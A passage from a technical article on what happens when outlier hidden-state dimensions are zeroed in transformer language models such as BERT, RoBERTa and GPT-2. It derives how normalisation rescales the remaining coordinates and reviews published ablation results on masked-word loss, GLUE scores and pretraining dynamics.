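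A complete ablation through the parameters would also have to cover the embeddings and the output of self-attention. In GPT-2 large, that adds 50,257 entries of the token embedding, 1,024 of the position embedding and 1,281 parameters per layer for self-attention, bringing the total to about 282,000. Zeroing the token embedding entries would also alter the final scoring of tokens, which is unwanted, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. Overwriting the coordinate with zero while the model runs is easier and avoids this problem. The experimenter then chooses where in the computation to do it.

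### Other ways of zeroing a dimension

The table sets out the main options. "Running sum" refers to GPT-2's unnormalised hidden state, and a "normaliser" is any LayerNorm or similar operation.

| Intervention at index $j$ | What it removes | Do a later normaliser's statistics change? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: zero $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ of the output LayerNorm in all layers | The value that each layer passes on, also on the skip path; the attention sublayer refills the entry before the feed-forward network reads it | Yes, in every layer after the first |
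| BERT: the same in one layer | The value that this layer passes on; later layers can rebuild it | Yes, starting in the next layer, unless this is the last one |
| GPT-2: zero the feed-forward output weights and bias in all layers | What the feed-forward networks write to the entry | Yes, to the extent that these writes made the entry large |
| GPT-2: overwrite the running sum after one layer | Everything written to the entry up to that point; later sublayers can write to it again | Yes, in the layers that follow |
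| GPT-2: overwrite the running sum after every layer | Everything the entry would carry from one layer to the next | Yes, in every layer after the first and in the final LayerNorm |
| GPT-2: zero $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ of one LayerNorm inside a layer | What one sublayer reads; the running sum keeps the value | Only indirectly, if the sublayer writes something different |
| GPT-2: zero the entry after the final LayerNorm | The entry's direct contribution to the vocabulary scores | No, because none follows |
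| Either model: zero the entry in vectors copied out of the model | Nothing inside the model | No |

Published experiments cover several of these rows. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed BERT's outliers in all layers and also measured the effect layer by layer. They suggest that removing them in the last layer may do less harm to masked-word prediction because no later transformer layer receives the altered vector. The prediction head contains another LayerNorm, but a full matrix mixes all the dimensions first, so the zeroed coordinate doesn't directly enter that LayerNorm's statistics.

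Timkey and van Schijndel ablated a dimension in one layer at a time, across the last four layers of each model, by zeroing what they call the appropriate $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, these parameters belong to the LayerNorm at the end of the layer. In GPT-2, the only LayerNorm after the last layer is the model's final one. Zeroing its parameters at index $j$ removes the coordinate from the vocabulary scores, but the coordinate still contributes to the mean and variance used to normalize the others. This kind of experiment therefore can't detect whether the coordinate matters by setting the scale of the others.

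Luo and colleagues used the mildest intervention. They ran BERT and RoBERTa intact and zeroed the outliers only in copies of the hidden states. They then compared a word's vectors in two sentences to decide whether the word had the same meaning in both. The best accuracy rose slightly, from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. This improvement is consistent with the damage that Kovaleva's group measured, since cosine similarity works better without a dominant coordinate even if later layers need that coordinate.

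### How far the other coordinates shift

Suppose that one coordinate of a $d$-dimensional vector has the value $c$, and that the other $d-1$ have mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The mean over all $d$ entries is then $c/d$, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{(d-1)s^2+c^2}{d}-\frac{c^2}{d^2}=\frac{d-1}{d}\left(s^2+\frac{c^2}{d}\right).$$

After zeroing, the mean is 0 and the variance is $\sigma_0^2=\frac{d-1}{d}s^2$. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so the ablation multiplies the other normalised values by

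$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}=\sqrt{1+\frac{c^2}{d\,s^2}} .$$

The change in the mean also adds the same small amount, $c/(d\sigma_0)$, to each of them. The formula for $R$ is exact under these assumptions, except that it ignores the tiny constant $\epsilon$ in LayerNorm's denominator.

Take $d=768$ and $s=0.5$. Removing a coordinate with $c=10$ gives $R=\sqrt{1+100/192}\approx1.23$, so all the other normalised values grow by 23%. Removing a typical coordinate, with $c=s$, gives 1.0007. More generally, the result depends on how many times larger $c$ is than $s$:

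| $c/s$, with $d=768$ | Multiplier $R$ for the other coordinates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0007 |
| 10 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 1.23 |
| 27.7 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 3.74 |
| 234 | 8.5 |

The shift becomes large only when $c$ approaches $s\sqrt{d}$, or about 28 standard deviations for 768 dimensions. At that point, the coordinate contributes about as much to the variance as all the others together. Zeroing a coordinate ten standard deviations out, already an extreme outlier, would rescale the rest by only 6%.

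The last row of the table corresponds to the outlier of 180 in XLNet's final layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel measured a standard deviation of 0.77 for the other dimensions. If a normaliser came next, zeroing the outlier dimension would multiply the others by about 8.5 and add about 0.3 to each. No normaliser follows XLNet's final layer, so the published ablation there doesn't produce these changes.

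Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and doesn't subtract the mean. The multiplier becomes

$$R_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{c^2}{(d-1)s^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},$$

where $r^2$ is the share of the vector's squared length that the coordinate holds. With hundreds of dimensions, the difference from LayerNorm is negligible, although RMSNorm adds no uniform offset.

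*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) simulates the reverse of zeroing an outlier by making one value grow. The simulation draws 100 values with a standard deviation of 2, raises the largest in nine steps of 5 and applies RMSNorm each time. The other values shrink further with every step, and zeroing the outlier undoes this shrinkage all at once. The largest of 100 such values would start near 5 and end near 50, so by the RMSNorm formula the others should end at a little over a third of their original normalised size.

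### What the formula gives for trained models

The second form of the RMSNorm formula needs only the coordinate's share of the squared length, and Timkey and van Schijndel's figures on cosine similarity give a lower bound for its average. The table uses their figures for the top-ranked dimension in layers that have another layer after them:

| Model and layer | Share of squared length, at least | Multiplier if one zeroes the dimension there |
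|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 18% | 1.10 |
| BERT, layer 10 | 32% | 1.22 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 45% | 1.35 |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 51% | 1.43 |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 88% | 2.9 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 98% | 6.6 |

These rough estimates suggest a shift of tens of per cent for BERT and RoBERTa, which is large enough to take seriously but much smaller than in the XLNet example. In the post-LN models, the next LayerNorm receives the hidden state plus the output of self-attention, and adding that output may increase or reduce the coordinate's share. The shift is probably smaller in many other layers, because the layers used here are among those where a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity most.

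The two outliers of BERT-base can cause shifts of different sizes. Suppose both had a normalised value of 10 in the output LayerNorm of layer 11, before its scaling factor and bias are applied. With the published parameters, dimension 308 would leave the layer at $1.671\times10-0.667\approx16.0$, and dimension 381 at $0.185\times10+1.234\approx3.1$. If the other dimensions have the layer's average scaling factor, $s$ is about 0.76. Zeroing 308 would then multiply the other coordinates by about 1.26, and zeroing 381 by only 1.01.

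No normalised value among 768 entries can exceed $\sqrt{767}\approx27.7$, so the value of dimension 381 in layer 11's output can't exceed about 6.4. Zeroing it would cause a large shift there only if its normalised value were close to that maximum, which would leave the other normalised values close to zero. Its scaling factor is below average in every layer, so the same reasoning applies to the other layers, though less strictly. The normalisation shift therefore seems a plausible cause of some of the damage from zeroing dimension 308, but a less likely one for 381.

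An outlier with a small scaling factor may still affect the other dimensions through the normaliser. Qiu and colleagues argue that this happens in recent next-token models with RMSNorm, where they studied "residual sinks", fixed dimensions with large values at most tokens. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the sink is at index 304. The RMSNorm weights at that index fall as low as 0.004, while most others stay near 1. The large value thus increases the denominator, which shrinks the other coordinates, and the small weight then reduces the large value itself to almost nothing.

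Their appendix turns this into a bound. If the weight at the outlier index is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest weight $\lambda_{\max}$, the root mean square of the normalised vector can't exceed

$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2r^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.004$, the second term is negligible, and the bound falls towards zero as the outlier's share $r^2$ grows. The effect of ablating such a dimension would depend on where it is zeroed. Zeroing it in the running sum would enlarge every other value the next sublayer reads, whereas zeroing it just after the RMSNorm would remove a value that the weight had already reduced to almost nothing.

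BERT's dimension 381 is similar in that its feed-forward output weights are unusually large and the scaling factor that follows is small. If it does rescale the other dimensions in this way, Kovaleva's procedure leaves much of that effect in place. The feed-forward network can still produce a large value at that index, and the output LayerNorm includes that value in the variance before replacing it with zero. Nobody appears to have tested this in BERT.

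### Where the simple formula falls short

The formula assumes that the other coordinates average zero. If their mean is $m$, the exact multiplier is

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(c-m)^2/d}{s^2+m^2/d}} .$$

The effect of zeroing a coordinate depends on how far it lies from the mean of the others, $m$, before and after the ablation. In most hidden states, $m$ is small compared with an outlier, so correcting for it makes little difference.

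When a vector has several outliers, removing one has a smaller effect while the rest remain, because they inflate the standard deviation that the formula assigns to "the others". Suppose that two dimensions each contribute as much variance as all the ordinary dimensions together. Removing one multiplies the ordinary values by $\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$, and removing the other multiplies them by a further $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, for a total of 1.73. In layer 11 of GPT-2, where three dimensions account for similar shares of the variance, removing one multiplies the ordinary values by about 1.10, and removing all three multiplies them by about 1.44.

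This could help explain why ablating both of BERT's outliers together raises the loss by about twice the sum of the increases from ablating each one alone. Another possible explanation is that when only one outlier is ablated, the other compensates for it.

The value $c$ also varies between tokens and layers. GPT-2's massive activations occur only at the starting token, so zeroing their dimension may change the normalisation drastically at that token and very little elsewhere. The change would then affect the other tokens mainly through self-attention to the starting token. An average over all tokens would describe neither the starting token nor the others well.

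### What the shift does to the predictions

The effect is easiest to follow at the final LayerNorm of a pre-LN model, because only the vocabulary scores come after it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive it for the ablation of an attention head, one of the parallel units of self-attention. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normaliser's denominators before and after the ablation, their formula for the score of the correct token rearranges to

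$$\text{new score}=\frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{old score}-\text{direct contribution of the removed part}\big).$$

The same algebra applies to a coordinate zeroed just before the final LayerNorm, with $S/S'=R$. Zeroing it removes its contribution and enlarges all the others.

The enlargement alone can raise the loss. Suppose that a model gives one candidate a probability of 70% and another 30%, that these probabilities are accurate, and that the removed coordinate contributed nothing to either score. With $R=1.23$, the probabilities become 74% and 26%. With $R=8.5$, the first rises to over 99.9%. The loss when the second candidate is correct then rises from 1.2 to 7.2, and the average loss from 0.61 to about 2.2. The loss rises because the model has become badly overconfident, even though it still ranks the candidates in the same order.

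Rushing and Nanda measured the change of scale directly by ablating one head of Pythia-160M on a million tokens and examining the 2% where the head most favoured the correct answer. The denominator shrank on all of those tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Even a small ratio matters, since $S/S'=1.02$ adds 0.2 to a score of 10. In one head they examined, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

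These measurements are of a head's output, which spreads over many dimensions, so the ratios don't apply to single dimensions. They do confirm that ordinary ablations change the normaliser in practice, and that using an average instead of zero doesn't always prevent this.

### How the error grows over the layers

A LayerNorm gives the same output if all its inputs grow by the same factor, so when the ablation comes earlier in the network, the next normalisation removes any uniform enlargement. The shift of 1.23 therefore can't be multiplied by itself once per layer, which would give about 12 after twelve layers. The error still persists because a layer's output doesn't grow in proportion to its input. The biases stay the same size while the other terms grow, and the feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function. Both change the proportions between the vector's entries, which normalisation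 can't undo.

The position of LayerNorm affects which sublayers change most. In BERT, the enlarged values go from the attention LayerNorm to the feed-forward network, and the output LayerNorm rescales the result before it reaches the next self-attention layer. In GPT-2, the altered running sum feeds every later LayerNorm, and half of these feed self-attention directly. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, which both grow with $R$, so apart from the biases, the scores grow with $R^2$, or by about 52% when $R=1.23$. Attention then concentrates more on the tokens that already had the highest scores.

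For a pre-LN model, one can write the error in the running sum as $\delta_\ell$, the difference between the ablated and the intact hidden state after layer $\ell$. If the experimenter intervenes once and then lets the model run, it develops as

$$\delta_\ell=\delta_{\ell-1}+\mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}+\delta_{\ell-1})-\mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds. If each layer increased the error by 10%, it would be three times as large after 12 layers and about 31 times as large after 36. The 10% is only an illustration, and the error can also shrink. Rushing and Nanda found that later components often compensate for an ablated head, though only partly and by amounts that vary greatly from token to token. In BERT, the full procedure also makes a new error in each layer by erasing the refilled coordinate again.

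The formula for $R$ therefore predicts the change at the next normaliser but not the final loss. Measuring how much of the loss comes from the shift requires running the ablated model with the normalisers held at their values from the intact model, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes for GPT-2 small.

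## Results in BERT, RoBERTa and other models that normalise after each layer

Most of what is known about the effect on final loss comes from Kovaleva and colleagues, who zeroed outlier dimensions in six post-LN models: four sizes of BERT, multilingual BERT (mBERT), and RoBERTa. Each model has two or three outliers. Zeroing all of a model's outliers multiplied its perplexity by between 2 and 350, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 4% at most.

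### The loss in six models

The group tested the models on the validation part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of up to 256 tokens. They masked tokens with a probability of 15%, as in BERT's training, and measured the cross-entropy loss before and after zeroing each dimension in every layer. The control for a single outlier is the average over all the non-outlier dimensions, zeroed one at a time (766 ablations in BERT-base). The control for a full set of outliers is the average over 1,000 random sets of the same size.

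| Model | Layers | Outliers | Intact | One random dimension | Worst outlier | Random set | All outliers | Perplexity, intact and without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 4 | 2 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.93 | 9.6 and 19 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 7.4 and 25 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 10 and 93 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 2.29 | 5.49 | 9.8 and 240 |
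| mBERT | 12 | 3 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 1.96 | 6.92 | 6.9 and 1,000 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 2 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 2.00 | 7.85 | 7.3 and 2,600 |

Differences in loss of a few hundredths mean little. RoBERTa's loss is slightly higher with one random dimension removed than with two, perhaps because the masked tokens differed between runs. Removing outliers raises the loss by far more than this noise in every model, though the increase is only 0.18 for BERT-small's worst outlier.

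Kovaleva and colleagues overstate one result when they write that removing 24 parameters raises RoBERTa's loss by almost a factor of four. By their own figures, removing 24 parameters raises the loss 2.6 times, and it takes all 48 to raise it 3.9 times. Ratios of losses aren't very informative, because the loss is a logarithm. Perplexity increases 26-fold when 24 parameters are removed and 350-fold when all 48 are. The ablated model's predictions still contain some information about the text, because a model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary would have a higher perplexity, about 50,000.

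Across the four sizes of BERT, the damage from removing all outliers grows with depth, from 0.67 in the four-layer model to 3.21 in the 24-layer one. The procedure erases each outlier coordinate once per layer, so it intervenes more times in a deeper model. But depth can't fully explain the trend, because three dimensions are removed from BERT-large instead of two, and removing its worst single outlier does slightly less damage than removing BERT-base's.

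In BERT-base, zeroing all the outliers together does more damage than the total from zeroing each one separately. The same must be true of BERT-small, BERT-large and mBERT, because even if each of their outliers were as harmful as the worst one, the separate increases would add up to less than the joint increase. Zeroing one outlier at a time therefore understates how much these four models depend on the outliers as a group. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this also applies to RoBERTa and BERT-medium.

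### What the damaged models predict

Kovaleva and colleagues also showed RoBERTa's predictions for a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words masked. The intact model recovered four words and gave plausible substitutes for the other two, such as 1986 for the release year 1984. Zeroing two random dimensions changed only one answer, from "often" to "particularly". With dimensions 77 and 588 zeroed, the model filled in the passage to say that the film "was never on June 8" and that it blended "comedy, dinner, and horror" instead of comedy, action and horror. It predicted the end-of-text marker in place of the year.

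The ablated model also changed words that the group had not masked. It replaced the title with an opening brace and the word "lock", and "critical" with "rely". An intact model almost always repeats visible words. Training also rewards this, because some of the tokens selected for prediction stay unchanged in the input. The ablation therefore impairs both guessing from context and the final hidden state, which no longer reliably identifies visible words.

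BERT's output is less garbled than RoBERTa's. In the group's examples, "the river babbling" became "the child babble", and a sentence about ice described water "turned into a yu state", but much of the surrounding text survived. This fits BERT-base's lower loss, 4.53 against 7.85 for RoBERTa, although a handful of passages can only illustrate the difference.

Puccetti and colleagues looked for the same kind of change over 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. RoBERTa predicted the end marker far more often without its outliers than with them, so the marker's appearance in the *Ghostbusters* passage was not a chance result. They also sorted BERT's predictions by part of speech. Removing 381 made BERT predict more nouns and punctuation, whereas removing 308 alone changed the mix much less, even though it raises the loss about seven times as much.

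### Scores on language tasks

The same disagreement appears on the GLUE benchmark, a set of English-language tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each task for four epochs (passes through the training data), then zeroed the outliers and tested the model without further training. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but CoLA and STS-B use correlation coefficients multiplied by 100.

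| Task | What the model judges | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | The same, on kinds of text absent from training | 84.2 | −1.8 | −13.0 | −27.2 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
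| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 |

Removing a random pair of dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points.

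Removing dimension 381 does more damage than removing 308 on six of the nine scores, and less on the other three. The contrast is clearest on STS-B, which falls 23.4 points without 308 but only 4.4 without 381, and on CoLA, which falls 22.2 points without 381 but only 2.2 without 308. This is evidence against the simplest version of the off-distribution reading, in which zeroing any huge value degrades everything in proportion to its size, because removing one of the two dimensions should then be worse on every task. It doesn't prove that each dimension carries task-specific information, since two disturbances that affect different layers could also harm different tasks. But zeroing 381 probably shifts the LayerNorm statistics much less than zeroing 308 does, so the damage it does to CoLA and MNLI needs some other explanation.

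Removing both outliers affects BERT's performance on four tasks by similar proportions when scores are measured relative to random guessing, which scores about 0 on a correlation, 33% on MNLI's three-way choice and 50% on a balanced two-way choice. BERT loses about 57% of its above-chance performance on CoLA, 55% on MNLI, 50% on STS-B and 49% on SST-2. Kovaleva and colleagues single out STS-B and CoLA as the most badly affected tasks, which is true in points, but the tasks use different scales. RTE loses only 10 points, but its score falls from 61.7% to 51.7%, which is close to guessing.

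SST-2 also shows the most striking joint damage. Removing both dimensions lowers the score by 20.8 points, whereas the drops from removing each one separately add up to 4.0. On MRPC, removing both lowers the score less than removing dimension 308 alone. The group always fine-tuned from the same initialisation, so its figures don't show how much these results would vary from run to run.

### The 2022 replication

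Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base per task. They reported the average score and its standard deviation:

| Task | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 58.4 ± 3.3 |
| QNLI | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 88.9 ± 0.8 | 80.3 ± 1.5 | 74.5 ± 1.3 |
| RTE | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 62.1 ± 3.2 | 55.8 ± 1.6 | 55.3 ± 4.5 |
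| QQP | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 1.6 | 79.8 ± 3.2 | 74.6 ± 4.6 |
| MRPC | 84.3 ± 1.1 | 54.0 ± 12.3 | 64.6 ± 15.2 | 55.1 ± 16.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 76.0 ± 2.4 |
| CoLA | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 9.4 | 15.9 ± 4.2 |
| STS-B | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 17.4 | 78.1 ± 4.8 | 35.7 ± 15.3 |

The main result replicates well. Removing both outliers lowers the MNLI score by 26 points, compared with 28 in the original study, and removing two random dimensions again has almost no effect. The replication is not fully independent, since Anna Rogers is an author of both papers and both groups started from the same pretrained weights.

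The reversal between the two dimensions also persists, but it is weaker. Removing 308 still lowers the STS-B score more than removing 381 does, and removing 381 still lowers the CoLA score more. The gaps are roughly 2.6 and 3.2 standard errors, respectively, if one treats the runs as independent. But removing 308 now lowers the CoLA score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.2 in the original experiment, so grammatical judgement does depend appreciably on 308.

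Five intact copies of BERT differ by a fraction of a point on STS-B, but ablating dimension 308 gives their scores a standard deviation of 17.4. The copies share their pretraining and perform equally well when intact, so fine-tuning must have left them depending on the dimension to very different degrees. MRPC scores vary so much after ablation that one can't rank the three conditions, which probably explains the odd figures in the original experiment.

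For RoBERTa, Puccetti and colleagues give one score per task without a spread:

| Task | Intact | Without 77 | Without 588 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.6 | 85.5 | 59.4 | 44.9 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 89.8 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 65.0 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 90.4 | 64.2 | 61.2 |
| MRPC | 87.3 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| CoLA | 58.3 | 51.5 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
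| STS-B | 89.1 | 83.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |

In RoBERTa, removing dimension 588 does more damage than removing dimension 77 on every task. Removing 588 alone lowers RoBERTa's MNLI score about as much as removing both outliers lowers BERT's. With both dimensions removed, RoBERTa is close to guessing on QNLI and RTE. Its CoLA score is slightly higher with both removed than with only 588 removed, but the difference is probably noise because both scores are near the bottom of the scale.

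### Which layers matter

All these results come from zeroing a dimension in every layer. Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed BERT-base's two outliers in only some of the layers and measured the masked-word loss:

| Layers in which both outliers are zero | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| 11–12 | 2.67 | 14.4 |
| 9–12 | 2.81 | 16.6 |
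| 7–12 | 2.87 | 17.6 |
| 1–12 | 4.53 | 93 |

Zeroing the outliers only in layer 12, which affects only the prediction head, raises the loss by 0.10, so the two coordinates have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Nearly all the damage must arise inside the network, when later layers process a hidden state without them. However, dimension 308 has the smallest scaling factor of all 768 in layer 12, so its value may already be less extreme there than in earlier layers.

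The small effect of zeroing only layer 1 is harder to interpret, because later layers may simply restore the coordinate.

Extending the ablation from layers 7–12 to all twelve layers adds 1.66 to the loss, about three times the increase from zeroing layers 7–12 alone. Either the first six layers are especially sensitive, or the damage compounds as more layers are ablated. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because every set of more than one layer ends at layer 12, but a run that zeroed only layers 1–6 would help.

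Puccetti and colleagues zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, to separate the effect of which layer is ablated from the effect of how many are. In BERT-base, removing dimension 381 does the most harm in layers 4–6, both to masked-word prediction and to MNLI accuracy. Removing dimension 308 harms masked-word prediction more in later layers, with a peak around layers 10 and 11 and a drop in layer 12. The two dimensions therefore matter most in different layers, which is another reason to doubt that a single mechanism explains both.

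This may also explain why 308 matters more for the loss and 381 for most of the GLUE tasks. Puccetti and colleagues point out that fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output, where 308 has its effect, and suggest that these changes offset part of the damage from removing it. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, the fine-tuned models should depend less on 308 than the pretrained model does, which one could check by measuring the effect of removing 308 at each layer during fine-tuning. STS-B and MRPC fit this explanation less well, since removing 308 still does great damage there.

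The evidence for RoBERTa is less consistent. Puccetti and colleagues say in their discussion that 588 is disruptive in layers 4–6 and 77 in layers 10–11, as in BERT, but their appendix places the worst damage from 588 in layers 2–4 and 10. The appendix also describes layers 1–2 as the worst for the model. Layer 4 breaks their pattern, with a higher loss for 77 and a lower one for 588. RoBERTa's outliers seem to matter in different layers, but the exact layers are uncertain.

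### ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and a vision model

Kovaleva and colleagues extended the experiment to three more post-LN language models. They scored XLNet on its own training task, predicting words in varying orders. For ELECTRA, they scored the generator, the half of the model that fills in masked words, on how well it predicted those words. BART had an unusually high perplexity even when intact, so they tested it on summarising news articles instead. In each model, a few dimensions disrupted performance much more than the others when ablated.

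This is weaker evidence than the BERT results because the group chose those dimensions by how much damage zeroing them does, as it did for GPT-2. In BART, the group also zeroed them only in the encoder, which reads the article, and not in the decoder, which writes the summary.

The effect also occurs in an image model. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed two outlier dimensions in a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, accuracy on a test with 100 classes fell from 92.5% to 84.9%. Zeroing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.1 points. On an easier test with ten classes, zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy only from 98.6% to 98.5%. This model is pre-LN, so zeroing its LayerNorm parameters is a milder intervention than in BERT. That may explain the smaller drops as much as the kind of data does.

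### When the effect appears in training

The dependence on outliers develops during pretraining. Kovaleva and colleagues trained an eight-layer BERT-medium from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps. Some scaling factors and biases began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when the model's perplexity started to fall. The group left open whether one caused the other. Puccetti's group later pointed out that both events coincided with the end of the warm-up, the initial phase when the learning rate gradually rises, so the training schedule could have caused both.

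Puccetti and colleagues tracked how the damage from ablation changes over pretraining. They used the BERT-base model whose outliers are dimensions 218 and 674, one of the MultiBERTs, which have saved checkpoints up to 2 million steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI, then measured accuracy with the two dimensions zeroed separately and together. Zeroing 218, alone or with 674, clearly reduced accuracy only in checkpoints after about step 80,000.

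The 50,000-step figure refers to the parameters of a smaller model and the 80,000-step figure to the damage in a larger one, so the two are compatible. The outlier dimensions were the same at every checkpoint, even before step 80,000, when removing them was still harmless. Extreme parameters in a dimension are therefore not enough to make its removal harmful. Training also has to make the rest of the network depend on that dimension.

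That dependence grew over the first million steps, as the intact model's accuracy rose to 83.5% and accuracy without the outliers got steadily worse. Over the next million, the intact model gained only about one point, while accuracy without the outliers rose slowly, with large swings between neighbouring checkpoints. The swings remained when the group started every fine-tuning run from the same classifier weights, so they probably come from pretraining rather than chance in fine-tuning. These results come from a single pretraining run, so the turning point at 1 million steps could be peculiar to it.

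### No replication on newer encoders

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these ablations in 2025 or 2026, on the original BERT models or on newer encoders such as ModernBERT. The closest recent work, by Macocco and colleagues, studies next-token models. Other papers cite the BERT results as settled. Qiu and colleagues, for example, say that the outliers significantly affect performance and that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations in next-token models. That comparison is loose at best, because Kovaleva's group found abnormally large values at the outlier indices for up to 95% of WikiText's tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few tokens.

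The original procedure wouldn't work on most newer encoders. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists ModernBERT as pre-LN and its own encoder, also called NeoBERT, as using RMSNorm before each sublayer. An experimenter would therefore have to overwrite the running sum directly, as in GPT-2. Any difference from BERT's results could then come from the model or from the changed intervention.

NomicBERT would be a cleaner test of whether damaging outliers depend on position vectors added to the hidden state, to which Luo's group traced the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa. It has the same twelve layers, 768 dimensions and post-LN layout as BERT-base, so the 2021 procedure applies unchanged. But it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding position vectors. If NomicBERT has outliers that are just as damaging to remove, added position vectors can't be necessary for the effect.

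## Results in GPT-2 and later next-token models

In next-token models, the effect of zeroing outlier dimensions has ranged from almost no damage to a more than 300-fold increase in perplexity. The models differ, but much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were done. Researchers have zeroed between one and 38 dimensions, sometimes in every layer and sometimes only after the last, and have measured the effect by loss, accuracy or how much the predictions changed.

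### Zeroing throughout the network

In GPT-2 large, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the feed-forward networks' output to one dimension in all 36 layers. The loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 (a perplexity increase from about 20 to about 25). By comparison, zeroing the worst outlier in BERT-base nearly triples the perplexity. But disabling six dimensions of GPT-2 together raised its perplexity more than 300-fold, almost as much as removing RoBERTa's two outliers does.

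Silencing the six dimensions together does far more damage than the single result suggests. A 300-fold rise in perplexity adds 5.7 to the loss. The dimension that the group silenced alone was presumably the most damaging, so silencing each of the six separately would add at most 1.8 in total, even if the increase for that dimension was 0.3 before rounding. Testing GPT-2 large one dimension at a time would therefore miss most of the effect. The group reports no result for six random dimensions, so it is less clear how unusual these six are.

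Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 withstands the loss of one dimension because it is much larger than their other models, with 770 million parameters against 110 to 140 million for ELECTRA, XLNet and BART. This isn't very convincing, because BERT-large is twice as deep as BERT-base, yet removing its worst outlier does nearly as much damage. The ablation procedure may matter more than the size, because it removes less of the dimension in GPT-2 than in BERT.

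This kind of ablation can also damage larger models. Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions of next-token models with up to 13 billion parameters, including four GPT-2 models, five models from Meta, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. Removing at most seven outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. This is better evidence than the result for six dimensions of GPT-2 large, because the group chose its outliers by their size and persistence, not by the damage they do. In models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, the outlier values appear in every layer and at about 75% of token positions.

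### What happens to attention

Dettmers and colleagues also measured how the outliers affect self-attention. They zeroed the outlier dimensions just before the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and compared the largest attention weight with and without them. They tested each layer separately and passed its unaltered output to the next, so that errors could not accumulate. On average, the largest weight fell from about 40% to about 20%. With seven random dimensions zeroed, it fell by at most 0.3%. These percentages measure how strongly a token attends to one other token, not the model's confidence in the next word.

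A dimension can have this effect even if its value never changes. Suppose that it holds the same value $c$ at every token, and let $a$ and $b$ be the columns of the query and key matrices that read it. The query at token $s$ is then $ca+\tilde q_s$ and the key at token $t$ is $cb+\tilde k_t$, where the tildes mark what the other dimensions supply. Leaving aside the rotations that some models apply to encode position, the attention score is proportional to

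$$\tilde q_s\cdot\tilde k_t \;+\; c\,a\cdot\tilde k_t \;+\; \big(c\,b\cdot\tilde q_s + c^2\,a\cdot b\big).$$

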